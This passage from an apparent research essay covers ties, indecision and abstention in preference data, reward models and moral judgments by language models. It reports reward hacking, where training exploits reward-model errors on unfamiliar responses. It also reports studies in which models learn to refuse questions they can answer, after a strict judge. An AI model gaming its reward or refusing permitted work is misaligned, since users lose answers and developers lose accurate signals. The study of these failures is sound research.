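Both models treat a tie as near-equality, so neither can represent incomparability properly. With a weight of 0.45 on liberty, the scores of A, A+ and B all lie within 0.4 of each other. If θ is 3, Rao and Kupper's formula gives each pair a 49% or 50% chance of a tie. People might well decline to rank A or A+ against B, but they would easily rank A+ above A.

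Adding ties can still correct some errors. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that Rao and Kupper's model is true and that people who are forced to break a tie pick at random. They prove that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model will then underestimate how strongly people prefer one response to another, even with unlimited data. If θ is 3, for example, the ordinary model estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.77. They propose a correction for datasets that contain no ties. They also found that language models trained with the tie-permitting formula did better than those trained with the ordinary one, though other language models, not people, labelled the ties in that experiment.

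The kidney votes cast doubt on the assumption that undecided people pick at random when forced to choose. Rao and Kupper's formula, fitted to the answers of the group that could choose a coin flip, puts the popular patient on question 10 ahead by 0.92. If undecided people picked at random, a forced vote would shrink that lead to 0.56, but the forced group's votes imply a lead of 2.2. Forcing people to choose can therefore exaggerate a preference as well as shrink it, and a correction that assumes shrinkage would make an exaggerated preference look even stronger.

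Many developers discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 3's developers removed pairs of similar responses before using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues found a good reason for this practice, since adding near-ties to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. When they replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's, they could add the same pairs without that loss, and the trained models stayed closer to the original model. Here too, automatic scores rather than human judges had identified the ties. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) reports that including some tied pairs also helps reward models learn.

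A tie can also be evidence about the question rather than the two responses. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous language models and can declare a draw. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the usual practice of counting a draw as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Tang, Zhang and colleagues studied three sets of these contests, in which 30% to 40% of the results were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by a relative 0.5% to 3%. Draws were more common on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, but hardly more common between models with similar ratings.

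Whether to keep undecided answers depends on what the learner is estimating, which is why this only seems to conflict with Flanigan and Si's result that discarding them loses useful information. An arena draw often means only that both models answered an easy question correctly, which reveals little about which is better in general. When the aim is to learn one person's weights, indecision reveals how that person balances the features.

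### When annotators disagree with each other

Preference datasets also contain disagreement between people, and Zhang and colleagues report that developers normally remove it by keeping only the majority's label. The researchers traced more than 75% of the disagreements to causes such as ambiguous prompts or differing tastes in length and style. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The public version of one dataset left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

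*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers similar evidence from labels for hateful and offensive posts. Annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and those who disagreed often highlighted exactly the same words. They had read the post in the same way but set different thresholds for calling it hateful or offensive. On such posts, the trained models' predictions matched the majority label about 70% of the time.

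How ties between annotators are broken can matter as much as who the annotators are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers had judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so for about half of the data the "expert" label depended on a tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, experts and crowd workers favoured opposite responses on between 2.5% and 29.8% of pairs. On the pairs where both experts agreed and both crowd workers agreed, so that no rule was needed, the figure was 9.2%.

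Developers can keep the disagreement in the training data instead. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and nearly six times as much as using only the items on which everyone agreed. Part of the second gap may reflect the smaller amount of data left after filtering. Keeping every rating still doesn't separate firm disagreement from indecision. Some newer labelling schemes give annotators more options. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "tie" or a separate label for pairs in which both options were bad or which were impossible to judge, though that label again combines a verdict with the lack of one.

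### The case for forcing an answer

A forced choice takes one click, fits existing training methods, and gets an answer from every person on every question. It also prevents shirking, because annotators who are paid per comparison could otherwise earn money most easily by calling every hard pair a tie. Forced answers can reveal faint preferences that people would not otherwise mention.

Average results often change little when people are forced to choose, too. On each of the 15 questions in the kidney study, the same patient was more popular in both groups. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the learned rules lost at most 2.6% on average. Jha found that six language models ranked in the same order whether experts or crowd workers supplied the labels. The small number of models partly explains that result, since Jha estimates that the same differences between annotators would reorder a ranking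 of ten models 86% of the time.

These averages are less reassuring for a system that learns from individual labels, such as a reward model. Majorities of 60% and 90% favor the same option, but a Bradley-Terry model learns a score gap of 0.4 from the first and 2.2 from the second. Forced answers can also make a rational person look erratic, and the model will treat that as noise.

Regret may also be the wrong measure of the loss. A rule has low regret if it chooses whatever scores highest on the person's weights, but Flanigan and Si are careful not to claim that people most prefer such a rule. In the case of the two patients who differ by one drink a week, a rule learned from forced votes would give the lighter drinker the kidney every time, and its measured regret would be zero if people do give drinking some weight. But most people in the study would have given the two patients equal chances.

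A two-step question would keep most of the advantages of forcing a choice. People first say whether they prefer either response, and those who call a tie then have to pick one. Liu and colleagues describe this procedure as a way to think about datasets without ties. The developer gets an answer for every pair and knows which came from undecided people. Calling a tie no longer saves the annotator any effort. In the kidney study, the second step would have added 275 questions to 930, or about 30%.

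## What happens in training when a reward model declines to score?

A developer who knows which answers came from undecided people could build a reward model that leaves some responses unscored. But the algorithm that uses those scores to train another model must do something with every response it samples, including the unscored ones. Reward models usually score everything, which avoids this problem but creates another.

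### Why scoring everything is risky

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores are most accurate for responses similar to those in the set. Training then pushes a second model towards whatever scores highest, including responses unlike any in the set. For example, a reward model might score two batches of 100 responses, one familiar and one unfamiliar, with all 200 equally good. If its random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the familiar batch and 1 on the unfamiliar one, the top-scoring response will be scored about 0.5 too high in the first and about 2.5 too high in the second. An optimiser that picks the highest score overall will nearly always pick an unfamiliar response because of this error.

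Choosing answers for their high reward-model scores can favour those the model overrates, a problem researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They did not train the language model, but training also rewards high scores and so exploits the same errors.

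Some developers train their evaluators to always give a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a language model that judges pairs of responses and writes out its verdicts. During its own training, the judge earns 4 points for a correct ranking and loses 8 for a verdict that software can't read. Every readable verdict, however wrong, scores higher than an unreadable one. A judge that wrote "I can't rank these" would presumably lose 8 points, so it does better to guess.

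### A blank still needs a value

A common technique samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, blank and 1, where blank means the reward model declined to score.

| Treatment of the blank | Group average | Each response scoring 1 | Response scoring 0 | Unscored response |
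|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Count it as 0.5 | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.125 |
| Drop it | 0.667 | +0.333 | −0.667 | no update |

Counting a blank score as 0 discourages an unscored response as strongly as a failed one, so the model learns to avoid whatever the reward model can't score. On a contested question, it could learn to avoid the substance. Suppose someone asks about assisted dying, and the reward model gives a bland non-answer 0.6 and leaves three substantive answers blank. Counting the blanks as 0 makes the average 0.15, so the non-answer gets +0.45 and each substantive answer gets −0.15. If the developer drops the blanks instead, the non-answer's score is the average, so these responses don't change the model.

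Counting the blank as 0.5 can encourage or discourage it, depending on the other scores in the group. In a group of four, a blank worth v gets an advantage of ¾ × (v − m), where m is the average of the other three scores. In the table, m is 0.667, so the blank's advantage is −0.125. If the others had scored 0, 0 and 1, it would have been +0.125. The model therefore learns to seek responses that go unscored on prompts where it usually fails and to avoid them where it usually succeeds. Training may not keep these two lessons separate, since Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model rewarded for "I don't know" behaved almost as if it were making one decision for all problems.

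If declining to score a response gave the model being trained a higher reward than any score, the model would learn to seek unscored responses everywhere. Developers sometimes want this. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, cites some work that penalises uncertain responses and some that rewards them to encourage exploration. Seeking such responses makes sense while people are available to label them, but it is dangerous if nobody will check them.

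Leaving an unscored response out of training is the closest a training algorithm comes to treating it as having no verdict. But if the response is harmful, nothing discourages it. Its probability can also still change, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 100% and the network uses the same weights to produce all of them.

### Lowering a score or leaving it out

Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, so the size of its error measures how unusual a response is:

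adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 512 answers to choose from, accuracy on the school problems was 81.1% with the penalty and 71.5% without it. On BigBench-Hard, which was unlike the problems used to train the small network, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer reached 22.1%, so using the reward model's scores lowered accuracy there. The penalty never removes a score, and it lowers the score of an unusual answer by the same amount whether the answer is excellent or poor.

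Another method gives doubtful scores less weight. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". A concise, useful answer scores 8. A long answer full of bold type and buzzwords confuses the reward model and scores 20. The group's average is 9, so after rescaling, the concise answer gets −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66. Their reward model also predicts a range for each score, and they multiply each response's update by

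weight = S / (S + N)

S is the variance from real differences within the group, and N is the noise variance implied by the width of the response's range. If S is 4, a response with N = 1 keeps 80% of its update and one with N = 36 keeps 10%.

This stops the long answer from dominating, but the formula still uses the ordinary group average, which includes the 20. The concise answer therefore stays below average, and training still discourages it. Filtering, which drops doubtful responses, would correct this. The table applies each method to the same group and shows each response's distance from the average before any rescaling. The penalty of 15 is illustrative.

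| Treatment of the doubtful 20 | Long answer | Concise answer | Does the reward model abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +11 | −1 | No |
| Subtract a penalty of 15 | −0.25 | +2.75 | No |
| Reduce its weight to zero | 0 | −1 | No |
| Filter it out | no update | +2.67 | Yes |

The evidence for down-weighting so far concerns only the reward model. Pan and colleagues tested theirs on three datasets, using the half of the test responses with the least uncertain scores. It explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation in the reference scores, while an ordinary reward model explained 36%, 56% and 85% on a random half. The uncertainty estimates pick out more predictable responses, but Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of the language models trained this way to future work.

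Filtering can also happen earlier, when developers assemble the comparisons. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, made 3,600 comparisons between answers to legal questions, discarded the ties and kept 1,220. A reward model trained on the remaining third never sees the discarded pairs, so it doesn't learn to abstain on them and will still score similar ones.

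### Asking a stronger judge

When a reward model declines to score a pair of responses, a stronger model can also judge the pair instead. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a fast reward model on about 6,800 human comparisons. If a new pair is too unlike the training data, the reward model abstains and the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict, so the system still returns an answer. They tested the system on RM-Bench, a set of nearly 12,000 comparisons in which style often misleads reward models.

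| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Much of the gain comes from using a better judge, since sending it random pairs also helps. Sending it the uncertain pairs instead of random ones adds at most about five points. Sending it every pair would be more accurate but took about eleven times as long as using the reward model alone.

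Xu and colleagues also used the system to train a language model, which few studies of this kind do. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the model's win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. It rose to 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and to 28.5% when the judge decided a similar share chosen at random. These gains are much smaller than the gains in the reward model's accuracy.

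The results are mixed on safety questions, which come closest to values. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge gave 90.0% accuracy, while sending random pairs gave 91.6%. On RM-Bench, sending the uncertain pairs gave higher accuracy than sending random ones, 92.7% compared with 91.6%. The reward model was already about as accurate as the judge on safety, so the judge had little to correct.

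Xu and colleagues distinguish a lack of data, which a stronger judge may make up for, from variation in human preferences, which it can't remove. By design, they send a pair to the judge only for lack of data. If people divide evenly over two responses of a familiar kind, the reward model keeps the pair and predicts something near 50/50. If the judge calls a tie, the system enters 50/50, so training receives a value in both cases.

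### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

All these methods need an estimate of where the reward model's scores are unreliable. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of getting one. Two train an ensemble, a set of slightly different models, and measure how much their scores differ. The third scores the response repeatedly with random parts of a single model switched off, and the fourth calculates a statistical margin of error for the final layer. None of the four was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice among them, and those that reuse a fixed model's features did much better when that model had already been trained to score responses.

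The estimates were reasonably well calibrated. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was typically below ten percentage points, but larger models tended to be overconfident. *RewardUQ* tested the estimates on a benchmark of finished responses, not during training, when the model learning from the rewards keeps producing new kinds of response.

Bradley-Terry scores also have an arbitrary zero point, so two reward models can agree completely about a pair of responses even if one scores both 100 points higher than the other does. Estimating an ensemble's uncertainty from each response separately would then give a very high value despite the agreement. To address this, *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles to keep their scores centred near zero, while Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model compare pairs directly.

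*RewardUQ* counts a preference as confident when the two responses' score ranges don't overlap. A rule that abstained whenever the ranges overlapped would work badly for incomparable values. If the permissible weight on liberty runs from 0.3 to 0.6, policy A is worth between 4.5 and 6.0, and the improved policy A+ between 4.65 and 6.3. The rule would return no verdict because these ranges overlap, even though A+ is better at every weight. A reward model that uses a range of permissible weights therefore has to compare the options at each weight.

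### Teaching the trained model to decline

A reward model can also score every response and give its highest scores to those that decline to judge. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) used this approach to train a model that answers questions about images. In one example, a user asks about unlabeled capsules that might be vitamins or something dangerous. The reward model separately scores the description of the image and the judgment of whether the image shows enough to answer. In the paper's test on ambiguous images, the model is correct only if it declines because of the ambiguity, so confident refusals and confident answers both count as wrong. Training with the new reward made the model decline for this reason considerably more often and left its accuracy on clear images roughly unchanged. The reward model does reach a verdict in such cases, which is that the response should decline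 because a fact is missing. In the capsule example, a label on the bottle would supply that fact.

A model can also learn to decline by accident. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge model estimated the probability that each answer was right and accepted those above a threshold. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At the ordinary threshold of 50%, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the trained models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, which required a probability above 98%. The judge gave a 96% probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, so that answer earned 0.

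The 750 training questions included some about the capitals of former states. The model Llama-3.1-8B answered twelve of these correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including those of Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

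To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the twelve verdicts. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the real answer key, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve training answers scored 1, and 90% when all twelve scored 0. Across four judges, the trained model also refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

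The usual safeguards did not catch the problem. A majority vote of five judges produced the same refusals, because the judges were unsure about the same answers. Overall accuracy and abstention rates also looked normal. Models trained with a strict judge withheld about as many answers they knew as models trained with random rejections at the same rate, but concentrated their refusals on particular kinds of question. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and the model's refusals the same way afterwards.

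These judges never returned a blank. The developer's threshold gave a 0 to answers a judge rated as probably right but without enough confidence, which has the same effect as counting a blank as 0. Dropping those answers would have removed the false lesson about former states, but also some of the pressure to say "I don't know" when unsure. Yue and Vance's alternative uses no judge. They sample 32 answers from the untrained model and reward the majority answer if at least 20 agree. Otherwise, they reward only "I don't know". This did about as well as training with the answer key, and Llama refused only 11% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly.

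That alternative would be hard to apply to values. A model might choose liberty over welfare in all 32 samples because of a habit from earlier training, and the vote would reward the habit. Whether the accidental refusals would also occur with values is unknown. If a judge gave low confidence to a few good answers about euthanasia, the model being trained might stop answering questions about medical ethics. Yue and Vance tested this once, on a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories, so the experiment could not settle the question.

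### Judges that abstain with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a judge that compares two responses and returns no verdict if its confidence is below a threshold. To estimate confidence, the system shows a language model a few past choices by one human annotator and asks for a preference, then repeats this for other annotators. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.

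The developer chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority. Using 500 pairs with known human preferences, the system starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it as long as a statistical upper limit on the error rate stays at or below 10%. The guarantee covers only the pairs the judge decides, so abstentions do not dilute the error rate. If the first judge abstains, the pair goes to a stronger one, and if the strongest abstains, the system returns no verdict.

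On summaries of online posts, the system gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs and met the 90% target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 judging every pair never met it. On conversations with chatbots, with an 80% target, the system gave a verdict on 79.1% of pairs. Jung and colleagues also found that it abstained more on pairs that people considered subjective, which suggests that its abstentions reflect something about the questions as well as the judge's weaknesses.

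The judge was used to evaluate finished models. If it supplied training rewards, it would leave 44% of the summary pairs unscored, and the developer would again have to choose between 0, 0.5 and no update. The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the 500 used to set the threshold, but training changes the responses, so the developer would have to keep collecting human preferences and resetting the threshold. Because the target is the majority's choice, a verdict counts as equally correct whether three of five annotators share it or all five do.

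### Ties and contested values

A reward model that can't abstain might at least avoid strong preferences where none are warranted. RewardBench 2 tests this with ties, which are questions with several right answers, such as the one about colours of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" −1 passes, because the gap is 3.6 and the spread is 0.4. The leading reward models they tested in 2025 scored between about 67% and 91% on this part.

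Even a small spread in scores can matter in training. Many group-based algorithms take each score's difference from the group average and divide it by the spread of scores within the group. If a group contains only "red" at 3.0 and "green" at 2.9, the two get +1 and −1, exactly as a right and a wrong answer would. The model then learns to say "red" every time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* leaves out this division when training its judge, to avoid magnifying small differences.

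*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of methods for judging responses, excludes all 102 of the benchmark's ties prompts because they don't fit its evaluation setting. These prompts test equality between correct answers, not the absence of a verdict. Malik and colleagues kept the benchmark's safety questions conservative in areas where users may disagree about what a model should do, so the benchmark provides little evidence about contested values.

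The training experiments also provide little evidence about value judgments. Yue and Vance used trivia, Yu and colleagues used problems with checkable answers, and Xu and colleagues used general requests. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) includes disagreement between annotators, but the annotators are simulated and the tasks are grid worlds and simulated robots. Its method, which reduces a reward when the annotators disagree about it, cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. It treats disagreement as a sign that the reward is untrustworthy, which makes sense if the annotators are making mistakes. If they disagree about values, the same discount would steer a system away from whatever divides people, however much some of them care about it. A discount that multiplied the reward would also shrink penalties, and so weaken the deterrent against disputed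 harms.

Xu and colleagues' training formula could be a better way to handle incomparable answers, though they did not use it for this. It gives each answer the average of its differences from the others in the group, so it needs pairwise comparisons, not a score for each answer. Suppose a group contains answers recommending A, A+ and B. The reward model ranks A+ above A by 1 and returns no verdict when comparing B with either, which the developer enters as a difference of 0. A+ then gets +0.5, A gets −0.5 and B gets 0.

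The zeros place B between A and A+, a ranking the values don't support. But the pushes on A and A+ cancel out, so the group gives no overall push towards liberty or welfare, and the model being trained still learns that A+ improves on A. A reward model with a single weight of 0.45 would score A+ at 5.48, A at 5.25 and B at 5.10. B would fall below the average of 5.28, and over many such groups the model being trained would learn to stop recommending policies like B.

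## Do language models withhold judgment where people do?

Language models will face moral questions on which people are undecided. Delphi, an early system for answering moral questions, was put online in 2021 by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. It was a language model trained on a large collection of crowdworkers' moral judgments, and it answered almost any input with a short verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Critics objected that training on crowdworkers' opinions gave it no authority to judge. Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi generally reflected the moral principles of the groups who had labelled its data (cited in Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024, *Right vs. Right*).

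Later chatbots can discuss a moral question at length and write that it is hard, but this doesn't show whether they withhold judgment in the same cases as people. Researchers have tested that most directly with the kidney questions.

### The kidney questions again

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 14 of the questions that McElfresh and colleagues had put to people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and each answered the whole set 60 times. When people had to pick a patient, they went against the more popular choice 17% of the time, while the models went against their own most common choice between 0.2% and 6% of the time.

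Those figures measure disagreement, not indecision, and even one person who answered the same question 60 times would mostly repeat the same answer. The coin flip is a better measure of indecision. People in the original study chose it for 30% of their answers, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people did.

The models may have avoided the coin because tossing one for a kidney sounds flippant, so Dickerson and colleagues replaced it with four other options: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected how Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered, but undecided answers remained rare under every version.

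The procedure may explain a little of this. Each model could see its earlier answers in the conversation, and a run of firm choices may encourage another. When the researchers removed that history, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin on two questions in which the patients differed only in how much they drank, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so on one. Many people would also flip a coin in such near-ties. Removing the history also changed some models' priorities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put light drinking ahead of youth with the history, but reversed that order without it.

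Some models may also have had few conflicting considerations to weigh. In a separate set of 28 comparisons, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health and drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose a light drinker over a heavy one. Like the DeepSeek models, people usually put age first, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. An evaluator that lets one feature override all the others never has to weigh them against each other, so it can be undecided only when two patients are equal on every feature it considers.

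When one patient was better on every feature, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. Most models also took a side on questions designed to be controversial, and on several of those questions they took the side that most people rejected.

### Teaching a model to be undecided

To see whether training on people's answers can correct this, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people who could choose the coin, then tested the models on 1,320 further decisions by the same people.

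| Model | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41% | 56% |

None of the models gave an undecided answer before training. All of them did so often afterwards, but they had learned little about when people are undecided. More than 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had not. If people flip the coin 30% of the time, as in the original study, a model that chose the coin flip at random would be wrong in about 70% of its undecided answers.

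Some of these errors were unavoidable. The training examples described the patients but not the person deciding, and McElfresh and colleagues had found that different people flip the coin for different reasons. If one person flips a coin for two similar patients and another always picks the lighter drinker, no single answer is right for both. A small neural network trained only on this dataset got 67% right, about the same as the best language model, which suggests that much of the limit on accuracy came from the data. A fairer target would be the share of people who are undecided on each question, and Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match such distributions.

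All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for those that people use in late 2026. (The methods for training abstention on factual questions might also do better than imitating individual answers.)

### When the best answer is not on the list

People may hesitate between two options because they would do neither. In one dilemma in *Right vs. Right*, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife, and she can either keep his secret or urge him to confess. Many people would look for a third option, such as keeping quiet for a month on condition that he tells his wife by then.

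In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept a core aim of each side. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options ignored. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest described situations an AI agent might face. Five people and 15 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged each dilemma.

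| Who chose | Picked an added option written by people | Picked an added option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 90% |
| All 15 models, average | 41% | 82% |

People abandoned both original options about three times in five. A test that offered only those two would record a preference for one of them, even though most respondents would rather have done something else.

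Neither policy A nor policy B beats the other at every permissible weight on liberty, from 0.3 to 0.6. A compromise that scores 7 on liberty and 5 on welfare beats both across that range. It is worth 5.6 at the lowest weight, where B is worth 5.4, and 6.2 at the highest, where A is worth 6.0. With the compromise available, nobody needs to rank A against B. An evaluator that reports "no verdict" on a pair could therefore prompt people to search for a third option, which they would have no reason to do if it named a winner.

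The models' behaviour is harder to interpret. They were twice as likely to choose an added option if GPT-5 had written it, while people were almost indifferent to the source. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap, but the models may also be responding to a familiar style of writing. Choi and colleagues note that their prompts stressed ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict, which may have favoured compromises. The study offered no way to abstain, so we can't tell when people and models chose a compromise as the best option and when they chose it to avoid taking sides.

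### Do models rank everything?

A different line of research suggests that models have no gaps to report. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have coherent values that a utility function can describe, and that this coherence increases with scale. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The prompt ended with an instruction to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

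P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. The formula fitted larger models' choices better, and cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every pairing of model and subject.

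This is good evidence that the models' forced choices follow a consistent order, but weak evidence that their preferences are complete, because the models couldn't leave a pair unranked. Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent could have "preferential gaps", and they use the average confidence of a model's choices as a rough measure of completeness. That measure can mislead. In the human kidney study, people who had to choose seemed very decided on a question where most people who were offered a coin flip took it.

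The formula would also hide some gaps. Suppose a slightly better A reliably beats A, a slightly better B reliably beats B, and neither improvement settles the choice between A and B. For small improvements to win reliably, A and B must both have small variances. But with small variances and about equal average utilities, the formula implies that the improved A will nearly always beat B. The formula can still fit most choices well, because most pairs drawn from 500 assorted outcomes aren't close.

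Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested close options with a version of the small-improvement argument. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, improving one aspect of the outcome step by step. A model then compared every version with 30 fixed rivals, 20 times each. A model that chooses an outcome over a rival should also choose an improved version over that rival, so the rate at which it chooses the outcome should never fall as the outcome improves. Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the seven-step series met this condition. The same models picked the better of two versions 97% of the time in direct comparisons, so they could recognise the improvements.

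| Model | Series with no fall, reasoning off | Series with no fall, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

Most of these models did better when they reasoned before answering. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, since one small dip makes a whole series fail. An 8% chance of a dip at each of the six steps would be enough to produce the overall result. A flat rate also passes, so the test can reward insensitivity. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best, had notably flat curves.

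Ajayi and colleagues read the failures as incoherence. They would be right if the models ranked every pair of options, because choosing A over B and then B over an improved A would be a contradiction. But if a model has no ranking between B and either version of A, its preferences permit both choices, and a forced-choice test will record a reversal. The pattern across subjects fits this explanation. With reasoning on, 89% of series about life and species had no fall, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom, where people disagree more. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training data.

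The researchers also point out that the models chose decisively, giving the same answer in nearly all of the 20 repeats. This is weak evidence against gaps, because they ran the models at temperature 0, where a model outputs its most probable answer. A 51% leaning and a 99% leaning would therefore produce the same run of identical choices. It would be more informative to give the models the option "I can't rank these" at every step. A genuine gap should appear as an unbroken band of undecided answers between a clear loss and a clear win, like the band between liberty scores of 6 and 11 for policy A. If the models were merely erratic, undecided answers would be scattered along the series.

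### What changes when neutrality is allowed

Mazeika and colleagues claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries. When they used a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. When they used a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair of countries.

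Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced format largely created the ranking. Their measure differs from the original because they averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country the model would exchange for lives in another. The neutral answers also don't show that GPT-4o has no verdict. "No preference" between two lives most naturally means that they count equally, which is a tie. Changing the numbers would help check this. A model that values all lives equally should prefer saving eleven people to saving ten, wherever they live, so if it stayed neutral, its answer would mean something other than a tie.

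In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) distinguished two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and the models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Behaviour varied more when the researchers asked the models to choose between actions in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. Llama models mostly still picked a side, while small Mistral models were neutral in nearly every case.

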